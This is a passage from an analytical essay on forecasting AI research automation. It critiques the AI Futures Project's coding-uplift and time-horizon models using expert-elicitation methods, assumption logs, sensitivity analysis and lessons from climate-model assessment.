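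1. An analyst defines each quantity so precisely that someone could later measure it. For coding uplift, this means specifying which engineers, which tasks and what they would use without AI.
2. The analyst chooses experts with different backgrounds and records their interests.
3. The experts receive the same evidence and practise expressing uncertainty as probabilities.
4. Each expert privately gives a range and a middle value, with reasons.
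5. In some versions, the experts discuss their differences and then revise their answers privately.
6. The analyst combines the answers using a rule chosen in advance, and publishes the individual answers along with the result.

The simplest way to combine experts' judgments is to give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, often called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. Researchers have used the method to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

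For each test question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions should fall into the intervals in about those proportions.

Cooke measures the gap between the expected proportions *p* and the actual proportions *s* as

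D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

For N questions, the analyst compares 2ND to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by chance.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. For Ana, one true answer falls in the first interval, four in the second, four in the third and one in the fourth, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.83. For Ben, the counts are 3, 3, 2 and 2, so half of the answers lie outside a range that should contain 90% of them, and his score is about 0.014.

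Experts could get a high accuracy score just by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If Ben's information score were twice Ana's, Ana would still get about 30 times Ben's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst usually sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best on the test questions.

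Testing performance weighting on the same questions used to set the weights makes it look better than it is. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the questions and check them on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 studies. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of them on a measure that combined accuracy and information, because it gave narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, equal weighting did better on the held-back questions.

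Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had been more sceptical in 2008. He left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily happen by chance. Cooke's side replied that leaving out single questions is unfair to performance weighting. The later evidence is stronger, though it comes partly from the method's inventor. Neither result shows whether skill on the test questions carries over to the questions that matter, whose answers are often unavailable for years.

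This last problem is serious for AI. Experts could predict the results of a coding study before its release, or the time horizon of the next major AI model, and an analyst could score their predictions within months. But someone who is good at predicting the next model may have no special insight into when a company could do without its engineers. With few experts, the weighting may also amount to picking one person. A sensible compromise would be to publish both the equally weighted and the performance-weighted answers, and to investigate the reason if they differ a lot.

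### The inputs to the coding-uplift model

For the AI Futures Project's August 2026 coding-uplift model, each of the three authors set their own values for the model's three inputs, without using a procedure like this. Daniel Kokotajlo explained where each value came from, so a reviewer can draw up an assumptions log, a list of every assumption with its source, owner and quality. A full log would also record how much each assumption affects the result.

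In the log below, A means a published measurement of the right quantity with no serious known bias. B means a published measurement with a known bias. C means a self-report, or an estimate with at least some public working. D means an opinion with no public working.

| Kokotajlo's input | Source | Who supplied it | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift: 2 | Study finding 1.04 to 1.2 | METR | B | People who expected AI to help were less likely to take part |
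| Present uplift: 2 | Survey averaging 4 | Anthropic's staff | C | Staff are judging their own productivity with their employer's product |
| Present uplift: 2 | Private estimate of 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt | D | Unpublished, and covers all AI research labour |
| Doubling time: 5 months | Two surveys implying about 3.5 months | Anthropic's staff, with a correction by the forecasters | C | Two data points from different groups |
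| Doubling time: 5 months | Sense that growth is slower | Eli Lifland and Greenblatt | D | Subjective impression |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder: 20 | Full model's median of 32, lowered by judgement | AI Futures Project | C | Depends on the full model's other assumptions |

The grades describe how well an outsider could check each source, and none of the sources gets an A. A source graded D may still be right, and Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, may well be better informed than most survey respondents.

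The sources disagree about present uplift more than they seem to, because the quantity that grows in the model is uplift minus one. This is 0.04 at the bottom of METR's range and 3 in the Anthropic survey, a 75-fold difference. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound and settled on 2 after considering the other sources. That is a reasonable choice, but he didn't use a formula to reach it, so another forecaster with the same evidence could choose 1.5 or 3.

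Staff surveys deserve particular caution. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and people have had more practice with them, but the trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI is helping. Kokotajlo also thinks that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

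The doubling time is based on two Anthropic surveys, which put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by using the date when a model on the trend would have reached the same level, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

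Kokotajlo argued that biased answers would not distort this estimate unless the bias had been growing. That is fair, but the two surveys differed in other ways. The 1.25 was a median among staff chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean. Heavy users probably gained more than their colleagues, in which case real growth was even faster. But if the first survey had found 1.5 instead of 1.25, the same correction would give a doubling time of nearly five months. A small difference in who answered can change an estimate from two surveys that much.

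Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower. Actuaries may also defer to experts, provided they disclose it, as Kokotajlo did. But Greenblatt now influences two of the three inputs, and Lifland is a co-author whose values appear beside Kokotajlo's for comparison. If their values for this input are close, that is partly because Kokotajlo moved his towards Lifland's.

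The simple model takes its uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder from the full AI Futures Model, whose median is 32. It uses a lower value because the full model ignores the possibility of using AI on coding tasks less efficiently than humans, but the size of the reduction was not derived. The simple model reportedly gives similar results to the full one, which is less surprising because the full model supplied one of its three inputs.

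The log should also cover judgements the forecasters made after running the model. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland pushed the date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Their reasons are sensible, but nothing explains why Halstead cut the probability by 10 percentage points instead of 5 or 20. These judgements greatly affect the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues show that, with the same methods and much the same evidence, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

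By actuarial standards, the August paper does fairly well on disclosure. It names the people Kokotajlo deferred to, gives reasons for most values and explains several changes since April. It is weaker in that it uses a private estimate outsiders can't check and states no rule for combining sources that disagree.

### Common-source error

Forecasts that depend on the same data or advisers can all be wrong for the same reason, a problem called common-source error. For example, if three people read the time from the same clock, their agreement doesn't show that the clock is right.

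Statisticians can measure the loss. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, together they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Three forecasts with uncorrelated errors are worth three. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.15, so the second and third add almost nothing. Nobody knows the correlation for AI forecasts, since so few have been resolved, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

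METR's time horizons are the clearest example of a shared source. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called the time-horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time partly because a new version of METR's data showed faster growth. Anyone else extrapolating METR's series would have had reason to do the same. A reader who saw several forecasts shift to earlier dates that spring might therefore have mistaken one new piece of evidence for several.

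Advisers can create the same problem. The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to AI company researchers whom its forecasters respect and who expected automated AI research even sooner. It reasoned that if nobody at these companies expected it by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must be some evidence for it. That logic is sound, but those researchers have probably seen METR's charts too, and some will have read *AI 2027*. Their expectations may therefore partly reflect the forecasters' own earlier argument.

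This affects how reassuring it is that the three methods gave similar dates in August. Kokotajlo wrote in the piece by Lifland and colleagues that the methods had "independently" given basically the same answer, and became slightly more confident in the model's date.

The methods use different evidence. Time horizons come from METR's tests, uplift relies heavily on staff surveys, and revenue comes from what customers pay, so a mistake in METR's tests would not change Anthropic's sales. If the revenue method had given a date of 2045, the forecasters would have had to explain why, so the agreement between methods is some protection against a gross error in any one of them.

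But each method only helps set how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The full model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computing power and research progress each time. If those assumptions are too optimistic, all three dates will be too early. The methods therefore agree mainly on the level of ability required, and their agreement is much weaker evidence of how soon AI will reach it.

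The same people also chose the inputs for every method. The revenue method needs a growth rate and a guess about how much a leading AI company will earn when it has an Automated Coder, which nobody has observed. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year. The time-horizon method needs a guess about the horizon that an Automated Coder would have. A forecaster who already expects a certain date can therefore unintentionally choose inputs that make all three methods produce it.

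The forecasters wrote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing inputs, and that they had done their best not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, had seen the simplified uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs. Kokotajlo reported guessing the inputs without mentally working out the dates they would produce. But someone who has forecast AI for years can probably sense which inputs lead to early dates without calculating them.

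Kokotajlo also found that if progress continued at 60% to 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, the Automated Coder would arrive at about the time the other methods suggested. Kokotajlo co-wrote that scenario, so this partly compares Kokotajlo's present view with an earlier one, but it also takes into account the measured pace of progress since then.

The agreement among the three methods makes a large mistake in any one of them less likely. But most possible errors would affect all three, so the agreement is a poor reason to narrow the range of dates. Kokotajlo's confidence increased slightly, which is about as much as the evidence justifies.

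A better test would take little effort. The forecasters could recruit three people who have not seen the results, give each of them one method and its evidence, and ask for their inputs in writing before anyone calculates the dates. At least one of the three should come from outside the AI forecasting community, and someone other than the AI Futures Project should supply the assumptions about computing power. If the dates still agreed, that would be much stronger evidence than the current agreement.

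## Showing how much each assumption matters

Sensitivity analysis measures how far each input moves the forecast date, which the log of Kokotajlo's inputs doesn't yet show. Without it, a modeller may spend weeks refining an input that hardly matters while guessing another that could move the forecast by years. The uplift model is simple enough to try the main methods on with a calculator.

### Changing one input at a time

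The simplest method is to change one input, leave the others alone and see what happens. The uplift model's formula is

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's values of 5 months, 20 and 2 give about 21 months from August 2026. The alternative values below all appear in the August paper by Lifland and colleagues.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months | Date |
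|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

Present uplift, the hardest input to measure, affects the date most because the formula uses uplift minus one. Raising present uplift from 1.04 to 1.08 doubles that quantity and brings the date forward by five months, while raising it from 2 to 2.04 brings the date forward by about nine days. A small measurement error therefore matters much more if AI barely helps engineers than if it already doubles their speed.

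Modellers often draw such results as a tornado chart, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. Here the top bar would run from 13 to 44 months. The chart can mislead because the length of each bar depends on the range the modeller chose. The table uses an extreme value for present uplift but a fairly ordinary one for the doubling time. A fairer chart would use equally unlikely values for every input, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

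The method also misses interactions, which occur when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Lowering present uplift to 1.04 adds 23 months to the baseline, and shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months removes 6, so combining the two effects this way would give 38 months. Changing both inputs together gives 31, because each extra doubling is also shorter.

In other models the error could be much worse. Suppose a takeoff is fast only if AI can do nearly all research tasks and computing power for experiments is also plentiful. A modeller who starts with neither condition true and changes one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

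This problem grows with the number of inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof that the method is inefficient. If each input can vary between 0 and 1, the possible combinations fill a cube, and changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the ball that fits inside it. The ball takes up 52% of the cube with three inputs, 0.25% with ten, and practically none of it with the 33 parameters of the full AI Futures Model.

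Changing one input at a time is still the usual practice, according to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022). AI forecasters share this problem with researchers in other fields. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many fields and found that 42% did not properly explore the combinations of inputs.

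### Scenarios and simulations

A scenario changes several inputs together to represent a coherent view. Someone who believes Anthropic's staff surveys might choose a present uplift of 4, a doubling time of 3.5 months and a target of 20, and would get 9 months. A sceptic who chose an uplift of 1.2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 32 would get 36 months. Scenarios are easy to explain and capture some interactions between inputs. But the modeller decides which ones to run, and they don't show which input causes the difference or how likely each case is.

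Simulation accounts for how likely different input values are. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, calculates the date and repeats this thousands of times to get a spread of dates. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish this from sensitivity analysis, because the spread shows how uncertain the forecast is but not where the uncertainty comes from. For example, Eli Lifland's August dates run from 2027 to 2070, but readers can't tell from that range which assumption matters most.

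### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis uses the simulations to divide the uncertainty among the inputs. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one input, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

To calculate the index for an input Xᵢ, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages the model's output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the output. It is also the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ.

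For the uplift model, suppose present uplift is equally likely to be 1.2 or 4, the doubling time 3.5 or 5 months, and the target 20 or 32. The eight combinations average 21 months and have a variance of about 87. The four with an uplift of 1.2 average 29.4 months, and the four with an uplift of 4 average 12.8. Those two averages have a variance of about 69, so the index for present uplift is 69 ÷ 87, or 0.79. The index is 0.16 for doubling time and 0.03 for the target.

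First-order indices can miss an important input entirely. Let two inputs each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model multiply them. Fixing either one leaves the average result at zero, so both indices are zero even though the two inputs determine everything. *sensobol* (2021), a guide to software for these calculations, contains a similar example. The remedy is the total-effect index,

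Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

which is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew every input but this one. It counts an input's own effect and all the interactions it takes part in. In the multiplication example, both inputs score 1. In the uplift example, the total effects are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.03, barely above the first-order indices, so interactions are minor. A total-effect index does not reveal which inputs are interacting, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out, so an analyst who finds a large gap has to look further.

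These precise-looking figures depend on the ranges as much as a tornado chart does. Thomas Kwa's alternative timelines model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), is a reason to consider longer doubling times. Kwa assumes that people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI can't do. If AI can do a fraction f of AI research, the speed-up, or uplift, is 1 ÷ (1 − f), so uplift minus one is f ÷ (1 − f). In the model, that ratio grows as a power of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As long as effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, as in the AI Futures Project's simple model.

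Kwa starts by assuming that software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. Combined with Kwa's range for how readily better AI turns into automation, these growth rates imply a doubling time of 5 to 14 months. This may differ from Kokotajlo's 5 months partly because Kwa's fraction covers all AI research, not only coding.

If the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5 or 14 months, its first-order index rises to 0.62 and that of present uplift falls to 0.27. Interactions now account for 10% of the variance. Widening the range of one input has reversed the ranking, even though the formula is the same. A published ranking is therefore of little use without the input ranges used to produce it.

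The variance divides neatly among the inputs only if they are independent, and in AI forecasts some clearly aren't. Present uplift and its doubling time both rely on surveys of Anthropic's staff, so if the staff exaggerate, both inputs may be wrong. An analyst can group such inputs and calculate one index for the group, an option described in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020).

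The other difficulty is that a few simulations with dates of 2070 or later can dominate the variance, in which case the indices mostly show what causes very long delays. A ministry that wants to know whether an Automated Coder will arrive before 2030 would do better to score each simulation 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and analyse the variance of that score.

Researchers can use good rankings to decide what to measure next, one of the uses listed in *The future of sensitivity analysis*. With the August values, one careful study of present uplift would be more useful than further debate about whether the target should be 20 or 32. With the wider range, repeated studies that establish the doubling time would be even more useful.

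### When the formula itself is in doubt

All these methods change a formula's inputs but not the formula itself, so they miss structural uncertainty. For example, Kokotajlo's inputs give about 18 months instead of 21 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 25 if each takes 10% more. With a present uplift of 1.04, the same two assumptions give about 30 and 67 months. The gap is wider because small differences in the curve add up over more doublings.

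The AI Futures Project's breakdown of its 2025 revision suggests how much a model's form can matter. With Lifland's median settings, the revision moved the forecast for a superhuman coder five years later. New parameter values accounted for about one of those years, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff for another. The other three came from changing the model's form to weaken the effects of early automation and include computing power for experiments. A sensitivity analysis of the old model could not have revealed that three-year shift. Kokotajlo similarly judged that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values.

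Some structural assumptions have no parameter. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in every field as one more research milestone. People who expect a long delay often think that AI companies will struggle to collect data in fields outside AI research. If they are right, changing the existing parameters is a poor substitute for adding this obstacle to the model.

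### How climate assessment discloses dependence

Climate scientists also have to assess most of their forecasts before they can see whether they come true, and their models are too large for anyone to check every combination of inputs. These scientists have developed several ways to tell readers how much a conclusion depends on the evidence and models behind it.

IPCC authors use fixed terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. They separately rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree. If they give a likelihood without mentioning confidence, readers can assume confidence is high or very high.

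Separating likelihood from confidence would help readers of AI forecasts. A 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 could come from a long record of similar forecasts or from three people's guesses. Under the IPCC's scheme, both would be "likely", but the forecast based on guesses would also be rated low confidence. The ratings still aren't objective, since authors have to agree on them. Many readers also take "likely" to mean something other than the scheme's "at least 66%".

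Climate modelling groups run shared experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Every group runs a few standard experiments, such as quadrupling carbon dioxide all at once or raising it by 1% a year, and simulates the climate since 1850 using the same historical record of greenhouse gases and other influences. Many groups also run the same scenarios of future emissions. Because the inputs are the same, differences in the results come mainly from how the groups built their models.

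However, the number and spread of the models don't give a probability. If 20 of 25 models agree, that doesn't make the result 80% likely, because the models are the ones that happen to exist, not a random sample of those that someone could build. Climate scientists call such a collection an ensemble of opportunity. The groups that take part are the ones with the money and staff to do so, and many of their models share code or descend from the same earlier models. All the models may leave out the same process.

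In the latest climate models available for the IPCC's 2021 assessment, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The IPCC also used the observed warming, evidence from ancient climates and knowledge of the physical processes, and settled on a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

A similar problem arises with scenarios of future emissions. Research teams submitted more than 2,000 to the database for the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. The IPCC checked whether the scenarios' figures for recent emissions and energy use were close to the real ones, and 1,202 passed and had enough detail to estimate warming. This check can't make the remaining scenarios representative, because a team that submits 50 variants counts for more in an average than a team that submits one.

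AI takeoff models resemble climate economics more than they resemble physics, and climate economics has a weaker reputation. *When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how many small uncertainties multiply into a huge one in climate models, and it calls attempts to calculate economic losses 200 years ahead close to irresponsible. AI forecasters look only a few years ahead, but they too multiply uncertain quantities, and they have no equivalent of the laws of physics to limit the answer.

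### What the AI models publish

The AI Futures Project makes it easier to test its assumptions than most forecasters in any field do. It publishes a basic sensitivity analysis, and the five main sliders on its website control the most influential parameters. Visitors can change the other parameters in an advanced menu, switch off some features of the model, and choose whether it relies on uplift, revenue or time horizons.

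The website makes it easy to find assumptions that greatly change the forecast, but the size of the change depends on the baseline and range each user chooses. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. When Kokotajlo switched this effect off in December 2025 and left the other settings alone, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. METR warns in a note that the same parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Both figures may be correct for their settings, but without a stated baseline and range, a reader can't tell whether the assumption shifts the date by five years or about twenty.

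Epoch AI's documentation for GATE, its model of AI and the economy, briefly describes each parameter, leaves the reasons for the values to a technical paper, and does not rank the parameters by their effect on the results. Users can switch on three additions to the core model, including one for uncertainty among investors and one for the difficulty of moving workers into other jobs, which gives them a simple way to test how the model's structure affects its results. The documentation acknowledges the model's weaknesses and includes a general warning that the numbers are unreliable, but it does not identify which numbers readers should distrust most.

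The oldest of these models, which Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy, comes closest to full disclosure. In it, computing power and better software gradually let AI take over more tasks. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the model's website. Besides sliders, the site has a summary of 10,000 simulations, a second set with a more aggressive assumption about the computing power that full automation requires, a comparison of several scenarios and a report on the importance of each parameter. Epoch AI calls that report "superficial", but it gives readers a starting point for finding out what drives the result.

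*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson's later report with Tom Houlden for Forethought, is simpler to inspect because it has three key parameters and gives an estimate for each, along with the methods behind it. The first is how much software progress speeds up when AI takes over the research. The report's median estimate is 8 times, with a wide range of 2 to 32 times.

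Kwa's note has the clearest ranking. It plots the median date of 99% automation against each parameter in turn, while the others vary over their full ranges. This is close to the calculation behind a first-order index, and better than holding the others at one value. The two parameters that delay the date most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much effective compute has to grow to raise automation. The rest have modest effects.

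Kwa also states what would change the conclusion. A fairly pessimistic value for the difficulty of finding improvements moves the date only to 2034. Slow automation would delay the date to 2036 only if effective compute had to grow more than 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require pessimistic values for both parameters. Readers can check this conclusion only because Kwa published the thresholds. The range allowed for automation, however, extends beyond the 37-fold threshold, so slow automation alone could apparently push the date past 2036.

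Interactive tools let sceptics enter their own assumptions, but they don't replace a ranking like Kwa's. Outsiders have used them to good effect. *Now this is forecasting*, for example, tested another of Epoch AI's forecasting models by changing its parameters on the website. But most visitors will change one slider at a time, with all the weaknesses of that method. With 33 parameters and two settings for each, there are more than eight billion combinations, and the sliders don't show which are plausible. An official who reads only the headline date won't try any of them. The modellers know which parameters are sensitive, and they can report them in much less time than it would take every reader to find them.

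### Running several models on common inputs

Nobody appears to have run several AI takeoff models, built by different teams, on one agreed set of inputs. The dates that forecasters compare usually come from different inputs and refer to different events. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that GATE's median settings gave artificial general intelligence in 2034, and that Davidson's model, which originally gave 2040, gave the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Extrapolating the growth in AI companies' revenue until it reached $100 trillion a year gave the end of 2031. Comparing these dates can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the models' structure.

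The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is the closest thing to a common exercise. They applied several methods after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI.

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
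| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of an AI capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, and most of these methods don't use the full AI Futures Model, unlike the three in August. But one team chose the methods and settings, and the first method is a simplified version of that model. The inputs also differ from row to row. Davidson's model gives its date only if AI software can keep accelerating its own progress, which is much of what sceptics dispute.

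The last row needs particular care because it relies on a small and unusual group of simulations. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, and only the simulations that matched were kept. When the authors also required a plausible figure for May 2026, the forecast moved later. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so it is hard to know how far to trust the part of the model that happened to be right.

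Kwa's model is closer to a controlled comparison in one respect, because its projection of computing power roughly matches the AI Futures Project's after 2030. Kwa removed time horizons and research judgement, assumed that AI never fully automates the work, and still found 99% automation in 2032. This suggests that a broadly similar forecast doesn't depend on the full model's complexity. But Kwa changed at least seven things at once, some bringing the date forward and others delaying it, so errors could have cancelled out.

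Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* made a proper comparison on a smaller question. It fitted several kinds of curve to the same data on AI capabilities and tested how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of four measures, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line since 2023. Two separate straight lines fitted those three best, which implies a one-off change of pace rather than a steady acceleration. Two forecasters who agree on all the data could still get very different predictions for 2030 by choosing different curves.

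A full intercomparison would take more organising than computing. A funder could ask four or five teams to run their models with the same growth in computing power, present uplift and definition of the milestone, then repeat the run with one input changed. The teams would have to translate inputs that their models don't share, and some would object that the common values were wrong. Climate groups face the same objections and take part anyway. The result would still be an ensemble of opportunity, made up of whichever models were available, and few of them would be independent, since most of these modellers know each other and borrow each other's equations.

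### A minimum disclosure

Forecasters could do most of this now. At a minimum, they could publish a ranking of the inputs with the ranges used, the values that would reverse the main conclusion, and the results under at least one alternative model structure. Suppose the uplift model's conclusion is that an Automated Coder will arrive before January 2030, 41 months after August 2026. The table shows how far each input would have to move to overturn that conclusion if the others stayed at Kokotajlo's values.

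| Input | Kokotajlo's value | Value that reverses the conclusion | Evidence for such a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5 months | Above 9.7 months | Kwa's assumptions imply 5 to 14 months |
| Present uplift | 2 | Below about 1.065 | METR's study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low |
| Target uplift | 20 | Above about 295 | None; the full model's median is 32 |

This ranking differs from the one-at-a-time results, in which present uplift moved the date most. Only a present uplift near the bottom of METR's range would push the date past 2030, whereas roughly the slower half of Kwa's range for the doubling time would do so.

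Forecasters should also test changes to several assumptions at once. With a present uplift of 1.2, a doubling time of just over 6 months is enough to reverse the conclusion, and neither value is far-fetched. In the rival model, where each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, Kokotajlo's inputs still give September 2028, but a present uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about April 2030 with the same initial doubling time.

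## Checking a model's structure and code

A sensitivity analysis doesn't test whether a model's formula makes sense or whether the code follows it, so someone has to check both separately. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published the best-documented outside check of an AI timelines model, a critique of the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*. The critique was almost as long as the forecast. Another outsider, Peter Johnson, had raised some of the same problems that spring. Their work moved one forecaster's median date by more than two years.

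### The time-horizon model

In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecasters estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. They used two models. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizons. It works like this:

1. Start at 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading AI model of early 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic's central value was about 250 hours, or a month and a half of work. Eli Lifland's was ten years of work.
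3. Choose how long the first doubling takes. The central value was 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025 and faster recent trends.
4. Choose the shape of the trend. In the exponential case every doubling takes equally long. In the superexponential case each takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case 10% more. Lifland gave these cases probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic 50%, 40% and 10%.
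5. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, shorten the total because AI will speed up AI research, and subtract about a month because companies have better AI than they release.

A simulation repeated this many times, drawing most of the values from ranges. Lifland's median date came out as August 2027.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In the superexponential case the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is

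4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The horizon doubles infinitely many times within that period, so it becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length. The formula has no sensible answer for later dates. When titotal entered the year 2030, the result was a complex number, one that involves the square root of −1.

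The table shows how long it takes to reach Jurkovic's 250 hours from different starting points, before any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 seconds | 16 | 71 | 37 |
| 15 milliseconds | 26 | 116 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 206 | 45 |

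The curve's forecast depends little on the starting horizon or on the horizon required for a superhuman coder. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can do essentially nothing, yet the curve puts it only 15 months further from a superhuman coder than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was. Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it in 37 months instead of 29.

The date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. The curve would reach Lifland's ten years of work in 51 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and in 28 months if each took 15% less. The forecasters used 10% in every superexponential run, without explaining the figure or allowing for uncertainty about it. They also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's measurement had a margin of error. This mattered less because halving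 or doubling the starting horizon moves the superexponential date by less than two months.

The full simulation was less rigid than the curve because about half its runs were not superexponential. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most common date stayed in mid-2026. Lifland at first thought the model was responding reasonably, given how far the median had moved, but later agreed that it behaved unreasonably at very short horizons.

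Johnson explained that the superexponential runs had so much influence because they made up 40% to 45% of the total and nearly all finished within a few years. If 45 of every 100 runs were superexponential and all of them finished before the others, Lifland's median would be the date by which 5 of the other 55 had finished. Everything else in the model, including the evidence on what AI could currently do, would have little effect on that date.

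In a longer reply in late 2025, Lifland and colleagues argued that the nanosecond test was unfair. On a superexponential trend, doublings are slower at shorter horizons, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a good answer, since if doublings take 4.5 months at 15 minutes and shorten by 10% each time, a doubling at 15 nanoseconds would have taken about 16 years. But Lifland added a warning about changing the starting horizon only in May 2025, after Johnson's comments. The reply also does not solve the original problem, because the 4.5 months and 10% still determine the date at which the horizon becomes infinite, and the 10% was a guess.

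### A bug found by running the model backwards

Backcasts gave titotal a second line of attack. The model assumed that AI was already multiplying the pace of software progress by about 1.1, and Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. Between those points, the code raised the multiplier by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. Halfway to a superhuman coder it was therefore

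√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Running the same rule backwards gave a multiplier of around 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic had guessed in the write-up that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

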